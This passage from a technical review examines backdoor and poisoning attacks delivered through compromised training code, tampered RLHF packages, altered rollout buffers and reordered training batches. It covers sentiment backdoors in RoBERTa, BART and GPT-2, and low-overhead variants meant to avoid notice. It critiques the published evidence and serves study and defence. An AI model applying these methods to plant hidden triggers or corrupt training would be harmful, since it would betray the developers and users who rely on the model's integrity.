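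If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. If it is too large, the model loses accuracy on its main task and the developer may discard it. The right values depend on the model and the data. An attacker who runs the training can try several and keep the best, but a blind attacker can't. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that when two tasks conflict, there may be no fixed pair of coefficients that gives the best result.

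Their code instead calculates the coefficients during training with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), an existing method for training one model on several tasks. MGDA takes the gradient of each loss separately, $g_m$ for the main task and $g_{m^*}$ for the backdoor task. It then finds the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\, \alpha_1} \left\| \alpha_0\, g_m + \alpha_1\, g_{m^*} \right\|^2 \quad \text{where} \quad \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \alpha_0, \alpha_1 \ge 0.$$

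The shortest combination gives a small step, but it has the same dot product with both gradients, unless one coefficient is zero. If one dot product were larger, shifting some of that gradient's coefficient to the other gradient would make the combination shorter. Because the dot products are equal, a small step lowers both losses by the same amount.

Suppose a model has two weights, the main task's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the backdoor task's gradient is $(0, 2)$. If the tasks' coefficients are $a$ and $1-a$, the combined gradient is $(a,\, 2(1-a))$ and its squared length is $a^2 + 4(1-a)^2$. This is smallest when $2a = 8(1-a)$, which gives $a = 0.8$ and a combined gradient of $(0.8, 0.4)$. Its dot product with each task's gradient is 0.8, so a small step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers both losses by about $0.8\eta$. With equal coefficients of 0.5, the step would lower the backdoor loss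 by about $2\eta$ but the main loss by only about $0.5\eta$.

MGDA can't make progress when the tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. For gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, it gives each a coefficient of 0.5, so the combined gradient is zero and the model's weights don't change.

It also gives the larger coefficient to the task with the shorter gradient. When the gradients are perpendicular, as in the example, each coefficient is inversely proportional to the square of its gradient's length. Suppose the model has almost learned the backdoor, and the backdoor gradient is a tenth as long as the main one. The backdoor then gets a coefficient of about 0.99, and the main loss falls at about a hundredth of its usual rate. This could stall the main task, but it doesn't seem to have done so in practice. One of the models below trained under attack from its first epoch and still learned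 its main task.

### Results on four main tasks

The table gives the main-task accuracy and the trigger success rate, first for a model without the backdoor and then for the backdoored model.

| Main task | Training | Trigger | Main-task accuracy | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise objects | From scratch | 9-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects | Fine-tuning | 9-pixel pattern | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
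| Recognise objects | Fine-tuning | Single pixel | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognise objects | Fine-tuning | Toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Read two-digit numbers | From scratch | Two pixel patterns | 95.8% → 96.0% | 10% → 95% (add), 1% → 95% (multiply) |
| Count faces | Fine-tuning | Single pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Classify film reviews | Fine-tuning | A name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

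The object-recognition tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked the label "hen" at random and trained ResNet18 image models to give it to any photograph with the trigger. They trained one model from scratch for 90 epochs and fine-tuned the others, which means they trained an existing model further, for five epochs. They compared the fine-tuned models with the existing model before fine-tuning, so the small drops in accuracy may not come from the backdoor alone.

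The physical trigger was an Android toy. The attacker can't put a real toy into the victim's photographs, so the code drew green and yellow rectangles instead. The researchers then tested the model on photographs they took in a zoo. If the backdoor works reliably on those photographs, a crude drawing is enough to train a model to respond to a real object, but they report a single figure of 99% for this trigger and no separate result for the photographs.

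An attacker who uses pixel patterns may not need a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that an adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern designed to fool an unmodified model, has the same effect. A backdoor has an advantage only if its trigger is much smaller than a patch could be, if it needs no change to the input, or if it makes the model do something more complicated than give one wrong label. The single-pixel trigger meets the first condition, and the other three main tasks test the other two.

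The number reader was trained on 60,000 images, each made of two handwritten digits side by side. With one trigger, the backdoored model had to output the sum of the digits, and with another, their product (10 and 21 for an image of 73). Every possible sum and product is also a valid two-digit label, so both backdoor tasks can use the main task's output layer. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present this as a simplified version of a system that reads the amounts on cheques.

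The face counter had five possible outputs, from one face to five or more. When a particular pixel was off, the model had to use the same outputs to identify which of four chosen people was in the photograph, or to indicate that none of them was. The backdoor succeeded 62% of the time, the lowest rate in the paper. This experiment is also the furthest from a blind attack. The code can calculate a sum or a product from the original label, but for this task it has to determine who is in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read the names from the image's metadata or run its own face classifier. The victim's data must also contain the four people, each of whom appeared in more than 90 images in this dataset.

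For the film reviews, the researchers fine-tuned an 82-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa on 10,000 reviews. The trigger was the name Ed Wood. The clean model already classified 53% of the triggered reviews as positive, presumably because about half of all the reviews were positive. The backdoored model classified 98% as positive, so the backdoor reversed about 96% of the answers that would otherwise have been negative. Only a few reviews in the test set mentioned Ed Wood, so the researchers must have inserted the name into most of the triggered reviews. They also show two genuine reviews, both scathing, that mention him in passing and that the backdoored model classified as positive.

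### Do automatic coefficients make a difference?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the number reader, which has three losses to balance, to compare MGDA against a fixed coefficient of 0.33 for each loss.

| Loss computation | Main task | Multiply | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 95.76% | 0.99% | 9.59% |
| Fixed coefficients | 94.48% | 94.03% | 93.13% |
| MGDA | 96.04% | 95.47% | 95.17% |

The paper states that MGDA improves main-task accuracy by at least 3%, but the figures in its table differ by only 1.56 percentage points. The table also doesn't show how much the results varied across repeated runs. The model trained with MGDA was slightly more accurate than the clean model, which suggests that chance alone can account for a few tenths of a point.

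More strikingly, fixed equal coefficients, the obvious guess for an attacker who knows nothing about the victim, still planted both backdoors with a success rate above 93%. A blind attacker may not need MGDA on an easy task. MGDA would be useful if it made the attack reliable on models where a guess works badly, but a single comparison on a small model can't establish whether it does.

They also compared MGDA with adding the trigger to a fixed share of each batch, which imitates ordinary data poisoning. MGDA did better than every share they tried.

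### Time, memory and the chance of discovery

Ordinary training makes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count one additional forward pass and two additional backward passes for each batch under the full attack. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so an attacked step would take at least two and a half times as long as a normal one. An attacked step also uses more memory, because the framework stores the intermediate results of every forward pass.

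The attack code can reuse old coefficients instead of running MGDA on every batch, so the only added computation is the extra forward pass. It can also wait until the model has almost finished learning its main task. In the ImageNet model trained from scratch, the code attacked only when the loss was below 2. The developer's settings cut the learning rate every 30 epochs, and the loss fell below 2 only after the second cut, so about two thirds of the training was clean.

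An attacker who chooses a threshold of 2 has to know roughly how the victim's loss will behave. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore tested a version that doesn't need this knowledge. The code records the loss at every step, smooths the last 100 values and measures their slope. It returns the ordinary loss while the loss is still falling quickly, and starts the attack once the curve has flattened. This rule detected convergence on both ImageNet and the film reviews.

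The variant with the least overhead attacks only 10% of the batches and replaces half of the examples in each with triggered ones, so it alters about 5% of the training examples. It greatly reduced the extra time and memory. On the film reviews, main-task accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The paper reports no trigger success rate for this variant.

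A developer can notice a slowdown only if they know how long training should take. That depends on the hardware, batch size and other settings, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that many popular frameworks don't publish baseline training times. Running out of memory isn't a clear sign of an attack either, since a large batch can also cause it. But a company that retrains the same model every night has a baseline. If the full attack arrived in a library update, the next run would take much longer, and someone would probably look for the cause. The variant that needs less computation would be far easier to miss.

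### Text generators

A text generator has no single correct output, so the rule $\nu$ has no label to supply. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) wanted a model that summarises news articles normally but writes a positive summary whenever the article mentions a chosen name. They added a sentiment classifier to the loss, which let them train the summariser for positive sentiment without specifying the summaries themselves.

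The classifier expects words, but the summariser outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and no gradient can pass through the act of choosing one. They therefore gave the classifier a blend of all the words, mixed in proportion to their probabilities. The full loss has four parts:

$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{main}}(x) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{pos}}(x^*) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[ \alpha L_{\text{main}}(x^*) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{neg}}(x) \Big]$$

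Here $x$ is an ordinary article and $x^*$ is the same article with the trigger. The first two terms train the model on the main task and the positive tone. The other two, scaled down by the constant $c$, keep summaries of articles with the trigger accurate and push summaries of ordinary articles away from the positive tone.

The main experiment used about 204,000 BBC articles and BART, a model with 140 million parameters. Summaries of triggered articles were positive 41.2% of the time with an unmodified model and 65.3% of the time with the backdoored one. The ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap with a human summary, fell from 41.7 to 40.2 on those articles. The share of positive outputs from GPT-2, a general text generator with 124 million parameters, rose from 48.3% to 94.4%.

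These figures probably overstate how convincing the text was, because the classifier that trained the model also scored its output. One GPT-2 sample describes a killing and then praises "fantastic protection measures" and a "fantastic opportunity". In some cases, the backdoor also changed behaviour when the trigger was absent. The share of positive outputs fell from 48.3% to 34.8% for GPT-2, and from 83.6% to 44.3% for a model that summarised patents. The likely cause is the last term of the loss, which penalises a positive tone on ordinary inputs. A developer who tracked the tone of the output might notice the change.

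The experiments are a better test of automatic coefficients than the number reader was. The table shows BART's results with the trigger and $c = 4$.

| Coefficient $\alpha$ | ROUGE-1 | Positive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 39.9 | 52.2% |
| 0.95 | 39.0 | 71.1% |
| 0.99 | 41.8 | 41.9% |
| Set by MGDA | 40.2 | 65.3% |

The best fixed value of $\alpha$ had a stronger effect than MGDA, but a slightly higher value had almost no effect. An attacker who could not test the results would not know which value worked. This supports using MGDA, though the attacker still has to choose $c$. With $c = 1$, MGDA produced only 43.1% positive summaries. For GPT-2 and translation, the researchers set $\alpha$ by hand.

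The choice of trigger mattered too. "Mozilla" raised the share of positive summaries by 29.5 points and "David Attenborough" by only 8.4.

None of these experiments was a blind attack. An earlier version of the paper, *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021), lists training code as one way to plant such a backdoor but assumes that the attacker controls the training. A blind version would have to load a sentiment classifier inside the loss code. The classifier in these experiments had about 125 million parameters, nearly as many as the summariser, and it worked best when both models split text into the same units.

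Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested whether the backdoor survives later training. When they fine-tuned the backdoored summariser on clean articles with clean code, the share of positive summaries fell from 65.3% to 44.8%, only 3.6 points above the unmodified model. When they planted the backdoor in a general language model and then trained that model to summarise, a 6.4-point increase remained. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but fine-tuning with the compromised library would not, because the altered loss would plant the backdoor again.

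### Preference training

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred response higher, and the language model trains to earn high scores. Open-source packages handle all of these steps. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) examines what a tampered package could do. The paper reports more than 8 million downloads of TRL, one of these open-source packages.

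The reward model learns from the difference between its scores for two responses. If $r$ is its score for the preferred response and $r'$ its score for the other, the usual loss is $-\ln \sigma(r - r')$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. When the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If the software swaps the two responses, the loss becomes about 2.13, and training lowers the preferred response's score relative to the other. Entezami and Naseh swapped the labels in data the user had submitted, but loss code could do the same by exchanging $r$ and $r'$.

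Their package used a classifier to find the pairs that included hate speech, and swapped only those. The imagined victim wanted to train a model to avoid hate speech. The classifier flagged a quarter of the dataset's 6,192 pairs. Swapping all the flagged pairs lowered the accuracy of a reward model built on DistilBERT, a small language model, from 65.7% to 59.1%, and that of one built on GPT-2 from 66.7% to 63.4%.

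The overall drop is small because three quarters of the pairs were intact. If the test data had the same mix, a reward model that completely reversed its preferences on hate speech would lose about 8 points. The DistilBERT model lost 6.7, so it may have almost completely reversed its preferences on that topic while looking only slightly worse on average.

Evidence about the finished language models is weaker. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and scored the models' responses with the clean reward model. Models trained with tampered rewards tended to score lower, though the pattern varied with size. But the clean reward model is an unreliable measure, since it picked the preferred response only about two times in three. No people rated the responses.

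This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. It makes the model worse on a whole topic, and a user who cares about hate speech is likely to test the model on it. A trigger would make the attack harder to find. Entezami and Naseh cite data-poisoning attacks that reverse the preference only when the prompt contains a trigger, and tampered training code could apply the same rule in memory.

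### Game-playing agents

A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards for its actions, much as a classifier learns from labels. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor through the rollout buffer, which stores an agent's recent observations, actions and rewards until the next update. When their altered buffer detected white pixels in the corner of the screen, it changed the stored data so that the attacker's chosen action appeared to have been rewarded.

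Agents were trained on six Atari games, and each attack was tested over 150 episodes. The last column of the table shows the results for TrojDRL, an older attack that needs access to the victim's whole training code.

| Game | Score kept without the trigger | Score lost with the trigger | Attacker's action chosen | Same, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 98.9% |
| Breakout | 97.8% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 26.9% |
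| Qbert | 89.5% | 70.9% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Space Invaders | 98.0% | 77.9% | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Seaquest | 75.8% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 99.5% |
| Beam Rider | 91.3% | 92.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The altered buffer did about as well as TrojDRL, which makes sense because both tamper with the same quantities from different places in the software. But the attacker gained real control in only three games. Breakout has four possible actions, so an agent acting at random would choose the attacker's action 25% of the time, not far below the 29.9% in the table. In Space Invaders, the trigger made the agent lose most of its score even though it rarely chose the attacker's action. In Seaquest, the backdoored agent also lost a quarter of its score without the trigger, which an owner would probably notice.

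Vyas and colleagues claim that the backdoor survives complete retraining, because every new model learns it as long as the altered buffer stays in the software. They infer this from the design and don't measure it. The same reasoning applies to altered loss code. In both cases, it doesn't hold if the developer retrains with a clean copy of the software.

### Larger models, several machines and unknown victims

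The largest model in any of these experiments had 762 million parameters, and the largest under a blind attack had 82 million. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected newer and bigger text generators to give even better results, but in their one comparison, the backdoor had a smaller effect on the larger model. Positive summaries rose by 24.6 points in the BART model with 140 million parameters and by 19.8 points in the one with 406 million. Two sizes are too few to show a trend.

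Large models also train on many machines, which often each compute the loss on their own share of the batch and then average their gradients. Each copy of the attack code would then compute its own coefficients from its own share. If the developers split the model itself between machines, no single copy would hold all the gradients that MGDA needs. The 2021 experiments ran on two graphics cards and don't cover either arrangement. Fixed coefficients would avoid the problem, but the attacker would have to rely more on guesswork to set them.

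Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) re-implemented the blind attack in *BackdoorBench*, a shared test suite of 20 attacks. They left out methods that were hard to implement or gave inconsistent results with the same settings, so the blind attack's inclusion is modest evidence that other people can make it work. Their classification is less helpful, because it groups the attack with those whose author controls both the data and the training. That describes a researcher running the test suite better than the attacker in the original paper. Gao and colleagues had treated code poisoning as a separate type because the attacker sees nothing.

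The original experiments have the same gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote code that needs no access to the victim, but they chose the datasets, knew the training settings and could see how each model turned out. A stricter test would fix the code first and then have other people run it on models and data its authors had never seen.

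## Experiments that reorder or reselect clean training data

An attacker who controls storage or sampling can't rewrite the loss and can use only the developer's own labelled examples. Shumailov and colleagues presented the main experiments on such attacks at NeurIPS in 2021. They tried to make the model learn slowly or badly in some experiments, and to plant a backdoor without reducing its accuracy in others. The two sets of results should be read separately because the attacker had different powers over the batches in each.

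Suppose the loader would normally deliver six photographs, numbered 1 to 6, as the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Batch reordering delivers the same pairs in a different order, such as (5, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4). Batch reshuffling forms new pairs, such as (1, 6), (2, 5), (3, 4), but still uses every photograph once. Batch replacement can deliver (1, 6), (1, 4), (4, 6), so that photographs 2, 3 and 5 never reach the model.

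Reshuffling here means moving examples between batches, as in Shumailov and colleagues' diagram. They also describe it as changing the order of examples "inside batches", but they can't mean that, since the loss is an average over the batch and doesn't depend on the order of its examples.

### How the attacker sorts the data

During the first epoch, the attacker passes each batch on as it arrives and stores a copy. A black-box attacker also trains its surrogate model on those batches. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorts the stored data by the surrogate's loss and delivers it in the new order. The surrogate trains on the sorted data too, so its losses roughly track the target's.

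The experiments used four sorted patterns. The table shows them for six items ranked from 1 (lowest loss) to 6 (highest).

| Pattern | Order of delivery |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| High to low | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Oscillating inward | 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4 |
| Oscillating outward | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, 6 |

In reordering, the attacker rearranges whole batches, while in reshuffling, the attacker sorts individual examples and then divides them into new batches. A low-to-high reshuffle therefore gives each batch examples of similar difficulty. An inward oscillation puts the easiest and hardest examples together in the first batches.

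The patterns come from curriculum learning, in which a developer orders examples by difficulty to help a model learn. The attacker also orders examples by difficulty, but does so to make the model learn worse.

The surrogates were much weaker than the targets. LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, was the surrogate for ResNet-18, and MobileNet was the surrogate for the larger ResNet-50. Shumailov and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what the attack can do. They also report that black-box reshuffling did as well as white-box reshuffling. This is plausible because sorting needs only a rough ranking of easy and hard examples, which a small model can produce.

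### Damage to accuracy

The image tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 50,000 small training photographs, sorted into 10 and 100 classes respectively. The text test used AGNews, a collection of short news items on four topics. The table gives test accuracy, with the range over the four patterns.

| Data and target model | Normal training | Reordered batches | Reshuffled batches |
|---|---|---|---|
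| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews, small text classifier | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Each figure comes from the epoch with the best test loss, as if the developer had kept the best version of the model. For the reshuffled CIFAR-10 models, that was the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing. The four scores of 26% to 31% therefore measure ordinary training after one epoch, and the differences between the patterns are chance. Once the attack started, the image models' accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The attack did more harm than the table suggests, but any developer would notice it.

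The explanation doesn't fit every reshuffled model, although Shumailov and colleagues apply it to all of them. Their reshuffled CIFAR-100 models had training accuracies between 96% and 99.9%, which a ResNet-50 could hardly reach in one epoch. Those accuracies seem more likely to come from later in training, when the model did well on the sorted batches but badly on test images.

Batch normalization could produce that gap, because its layers use the current batch's averages during training but stored averages during testing. If sorting groups examples of one class together, the batch's averages reveal the class during training, and the stored averages mislead the model during testing. *Characterizing & Finding Good Data Orderings for Fast Convergence of Sequential Gradient Methods* describes removing these layers before training a ResNet-18 on single-class batches, because of a suspected side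 effect of this sort. The main results of the 2021 attack don't separate this effect from the effect of order on the gradients.

Reordering whole batches did far less harm than reshuffling. It had no visible effect on AGNews, where accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +0.9 points. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by 22 to 24 points, more than the "zero to 15%" that Shumailov and colleagues give in their text.

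### Old images or a bad order?

Much of the reordering damage on CIFAR-10 probably comes from repeating the same crops and flips rather than from the order of the images. Developers usually crop or flip each image at random in every epoch, so the model rarely sees exactly the same image twice. The attacker in these experiments stored the images from the first epoch and replayed them with their crops and flips unchanged.

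In an appendix to the preprint, Shumailov and colleagues report a version of the experiment in which the program resampled and re-augmented the data every epoch. Accuracy was then 90.2% with reordering and 90.5% with normal training. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.3-point gap could easily be noise.

The training accuracies fit the same explanation. The reordered CIFAR-10 models reached more than 99% on their training data, while the normal model reached 95.5%. A fixed set of images is easier to memorise than one that keeps changing. Shumailov and colleagues say their attack promotes memorisation, but replaying the stored images in random order might do the same, and their main table doesn't include that control.

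An attacker's options depend on whether the compromised component handles data before or after augmentation. A compromised disk can return files in a chosen order, but the training program will still crop and flip them afresh. Code that prefetches finished batches runs after augmentation and can replay old ones.

The training settings may also have helped the attacker. The CIFAR-10 models used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times PyTorch's default, and the influence of order grows with the learning rate. The momentum setting averaged over roughly the last hundred gradients. LeDoux (2026) points out in *The Order Is The Message* that momentum adds up whatever neighbouring batches have in common and cancels the rest, so a sorted sequence should have a stronger effect on the model than a random one. Shumailov and colleagues tried many other settings and concluded that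 the attacks work if the learning rate is high enough and the surrogate learns without converging immediately.

### One attacked epoch

A shorter attack might be mistaken for an ordinary temporary drop in performance during training. Shumailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly ordered data, attacked only the tenth epoch, and let normal training continue to epoch 100.

The most damaging attack filled each batch with images of a single class. It wiped out most of the model's progress, and the model took many epochs to recover. The attack sorts images by label, so it needs no surrogate. Low-to-high reordering of whole batches did less damage, but accuracy was still about 3 points lower at epoch 100, 90 epochs after the attack.

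That lasting loss is harder to interpret than the sudden collapse, because honest training runs with different seeds also end at slightly different accuracies. The error bars in the published graph show variation in accuracy between batches, not between repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 3-point loss exceeds that normal variation.

### Changing the answer on one image

To control what a model learns, the attacker needs to replace batches. In the simplest test, which used no trigger, the attacker gave one image a false label and used gradient matching to find a batch of clean images to train the model on in place of the mislabelled one.

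Shumailov and colleagues report that a few such batches were enough to change the model's answer on a single randomly chosen image, even though the model never trained on the poisoned image. Their paper shows a natural batch beside the poisoned image whose gradient it imitates, and a person comparing the two would have no reason to connect them.

This is much weaker than a backdoor, because the attacker changes the answer on one known image and gains no trigger that works on others. A model's answer on a borderline image can also flip from one update to the next during training without an attacker.

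### Planting a backdoor with replaced batches

The backdoor experiment applied the same method to whole batches with a trigger. The target was VGG16, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. One round of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker copies some training images, draws the trigger on the copies and gives them all the target label.
2. It computes the gradient of this poisoned batch, using the target model if it has white-box access and a ResNet-18 surrogate if it doesn't.
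3. It draws 300 random batches of clean images, computes their gradients with the same model and keeps the batch whose gradient is closest.
4. It feeds the clean batch to the target and throws the poisoned copies away.

The weights have now moved, so the attacker starts again with a new poisoned gradient.

The number of attack batches is uncertain. The text of the published paper by Shumailov and colleagues describes up to 20 attack batches for every 50,000 ordinary images over ten epochs, followed by 80 more. The caption of the results table describes ten epochs of normal training and then 10 attack batches. An appendix to the preprint gives 90. Shumailov and colleagues add that most models needed only three to five attack batches, so the exact total may not matter much to the success rate. But the total, and whether the first ten epochs were clean, matter to anyone trying to repeat the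 experiment.

The composition of each attack batch is unclear too. Shumailov and colleagues divide a batch of $B$ examples into $V$ that the attacker chooses and $B - V$ "natural" ones. A larger $V$ imitates the poisoned gradient better but conflicts more with ordinary learning. They say that "up to 30% of the batch is filled with natural datapoints". Taken literally, this means the attacker chose at least 70% of each batch, but a reader who expects an attacker to tamper with only a small minority could easily take 30% as the attacker's share.

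The notation is also a problem, because the symbol for the $V$ chosen items elsewhere stands for poisoned data. If those items carried triggers, the attack would be ordinary data poisoning. But Shumailov and colleagues say repeatedly that the model trains only on natural examples, so the chosen items must be genuine images that the attacker selected.

The search takes a lot of computation. Eighty attack batches with 300 candidates each require 24,000 gradient computations, about as many as 15 epochs of ordinary training at a batch size of 32. The target model needed fewer epochs than that to learn its main task. Five attack batches would require 1,500 gradient computations, or about one epoch's worth.

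### Success depends on the trigger

Shumailov and colleagues tested two triggers, each affecting 30% of the image. One looks like a flag and spans the whole image, and the other consists of nine white lines across the top. The table gives the trigger success rate for three batch sizes, with the standard deviation across target labels.

| Attack | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
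| None | 10.9% ± 1.5 | 9.8% ± 1.3 | 10.0% ± 2.3 |
| White lines, black-box | 17.6% ± 3.7 | 16.6% ± 4.8 | 16.2% ± 4.0 |
| White lines, white-box | 33.9% ± 7.4 | 25.0% ± 3.8 | 21.8% ± 4.5 |
| Flag, black-box | 56.3% ± 19.6 | 48.8% ± 23.3 | 68.1% ± 18.6 |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0% ± 13.0 | 77.1% ± 17.0 | 69.5% ± 20.7 |
| Poisoned data | 99.7% ± 0.2 | 99.6% ± 0.2 | 99.7% ± 0.4 |

The flag backdoor's weakest result, 48.8%, is still about five times the rate without an attack, even though the model in that case trained only on genuine images with genuine labels. The attack did little harm to accuracy on clean test images, which ranged from 78.0% to 83.4% in the attacked models and from 79.6% to 81.7% in the normal ones. Poisoned data was more disruptive than the clean-batch attack, lowering accuracy to 73.3% with batches of 32.

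The white-lines backdoor hardly works. A black-box attacker raised its success rate only from about 10% to about 17%. Both triggers cover the same amount of the image, so trigger size alone doesn't explain the difference in their success rates.

In their introduction, Shumailov and colleagues summarise the flag results as 91% for the white-box attacker and 68% for the black-box one. These figures come from different batch sizes, 32 and 128, and each is the best in its row. Without access to the target model, the attacker does 35 points worse at a batch size of 32 but only one point worse at 128, mostly because the white-box attack is weaker at the larger size.

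The standard deviations measure variation between target classes, not between repeated runs. For the black-box flag attack they are about 20 points, so some target labels must have worked far better than others. An attacker with a surrogate model could try several labels on it first, rather than risk blindly choosing one that works poorly.

The trigger also caused many errors that don't help an attacker who wants a specific wrong label, such as a speed limit for a stop sign. With batches of 64, the black-box flag trigger made the model misclassify 78.1% of test images but produced the target label on only 48.8%. At least 29% of the images received a wrong label that the attacker hadn't chosen.

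These triggers are much larger than those planted through the loss code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed only a single pixel to get a 99% success rate on ImageNet photographs, whereas a trigger covering 30% of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image changes about 300 pixels. A change of that size is easy to see and may make even a model without a backdoor misclassify the image.

### What the chosen batches may teach

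Shumailov and colleagues interpret their backdoor as controlling the model's decision when it makes a mistake on inputs far from anything in its training data. On this account, the flag makes an image look strange, and the model has learned which label to fall back on for strange images rather than how to recognise the flag.

Class imbalance within batches could produce such a fallback. Every image in the poisoned batch has the target label, so its gradient pushes the model towards that label in general. A clean batch with many images of the target class pushes the same way. A random batch of 32 contains about three images of any one class, but among 300 batches, the one with the most will typically contain about nine. The search for a similar gradient may therefore partly select for batches with many target-class images.

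If so, the attack should weaken as batches grow. In the most extreme of 300 random batches, about 28% of the images are from the target class at batch size 32, and about 18% at 128. The white-box success rates do fall as batch size increases for both triggers. The black-box flag attack does better at 128 than at 32, but its differences between batch sizes are smaller than the spread between labels.

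A simple control would test this by training the model on clean batches with extra images of the target class, chosen without gradient matching, and measuring the success rate with the same triggers. If the flag trigger still worked, gradient matching would explain little of the attack's success, and any sampler that can over-represent a class could plant this kind of backdoor. The main results don't include this comparison.

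### Fifty commas

Shumailov and colleagues also tried to plant a backdoor in a text classifier trained on AGNews, with 50 commas as the trigger. The success rate was 69% with batches of 32 and 5% with batches of 128.

Guessing among four topics would produce the target label about 25% of the time, so a rate of 5% suggests that the attack had no useful effect with large batches and may even have pushed the model away from the target. The averaging argument predicts this steep decline, since a large random batch rarely differs much from the dataset as a whole.

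The trigger, 50 commas, is as crude as the flag. AGNews items are short, so the commas can outnumber the words. The text classifier in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments first averages the numerical codes of all the words and punctuation marks in an item, so the commas can dominate the average that the rest of the network receives. The result provides little evidence about whether the attack would work with a rare name in a long document, which was the trigger in the film-review backdoor.

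### Later experiments with order alone

The strongest later evidence that data order can shape what a model learns comes from an experiment on arithmetic. LeDoux, an independent researcher, trained small two-layer transformers to add two numbers and wrap the result around at 9,973, as a clock wraps around at 12. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all those possible. Every model saw the same pairs the same number of times per epoch.

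LeDoux compared four orders:

| Order | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder on division by 99, the same every epoch | 99.5% |
| One random order, the same every epoch | 99.5% |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer | Learning suppressed |

The two successful models reached 99.5% accuracy within 660 epochs. The model trained with the usual practice of reshuffling the data every epoch could barely add.

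This counts as batch reshuffling because sorting individual pairs changes which pairs share a batch. A fixed order repeats the same batches in every epoch. The order that suppressed learning produced batches similar to the single-class batches in the 2021 experiment. With about 30 training pairs per answer and 256 pairs per batch, each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers.

The order also affected how the model represented numbers internally. Networks often solve this kind of addition by representing numbers as waves. In the model trained on the remainder-sorted data, the main wave had a frequency of 101, which is about 9,973 divided by 99. LeDoux found the same main frequency with every seed tested. No individual training pair holds any information about the sorting, and LeDoux concludes that order is an information channel that inspecting the examples cannot reveal.

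That conclusion seems right for this task, but the task suits it unusually well because both wrap-around addition and an order based on remainders are periodic. When LeDoux wrapped the addition at 97 and trained on 26.5% of the possible pairs, every order worked except the one sorted by answer, and a fixed order was only about 20% faster, in a single run. Order mattered most when there were too few examples to teach the task on their own. None of the four orders was meant to plant a trigger, and none of them planted one.

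An attack designed to do damage had a much smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a network's units output zero and stop learning by choosing up to 100 images to place at the start of training on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For each position, their white-box attacker tried every unused image in a pool of 5,000 and kept the one that most reduced the sum of the weights in a chosen layer.

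After five epochs, test accuracy was 95.04% with 100 chosen images and 95.93% without. Each condition had only one run, and choosing 20 images lowered accuracy more than choosing 50, which suggests that chance accounts for a good part of these differences. If the attacker follows the procedure exactly as printed, choosing 100 images takes about 25 million single-image updates, equivalent to more than 400 epochs.

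Li and colleagues also tested data poisoning on the same network. Adding 200 synthetic images with one label to the shuffled training set lowered accuracy to about 86–88% in most cases. Adding this 0.3% of extra data did roughly ten times as much damage as only changing the order.

### Theory and neighbouring fields

Two theoretical papers from 2022 directly address the 2021 attacks. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* analyzes problems in which one set of variables is chosen to minimize a quantity and another to maximize it. It gives convergence rates for training when an adversary picks the order of the examples in each epoch, and it presents these rates as justifying the effectiveness of reshuffling attacks. The support is limited, because the error bound still shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/K^2$ after $K$ epochs. Training under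 this bound converges more slowly, whereas in the image experiments it collapsed.

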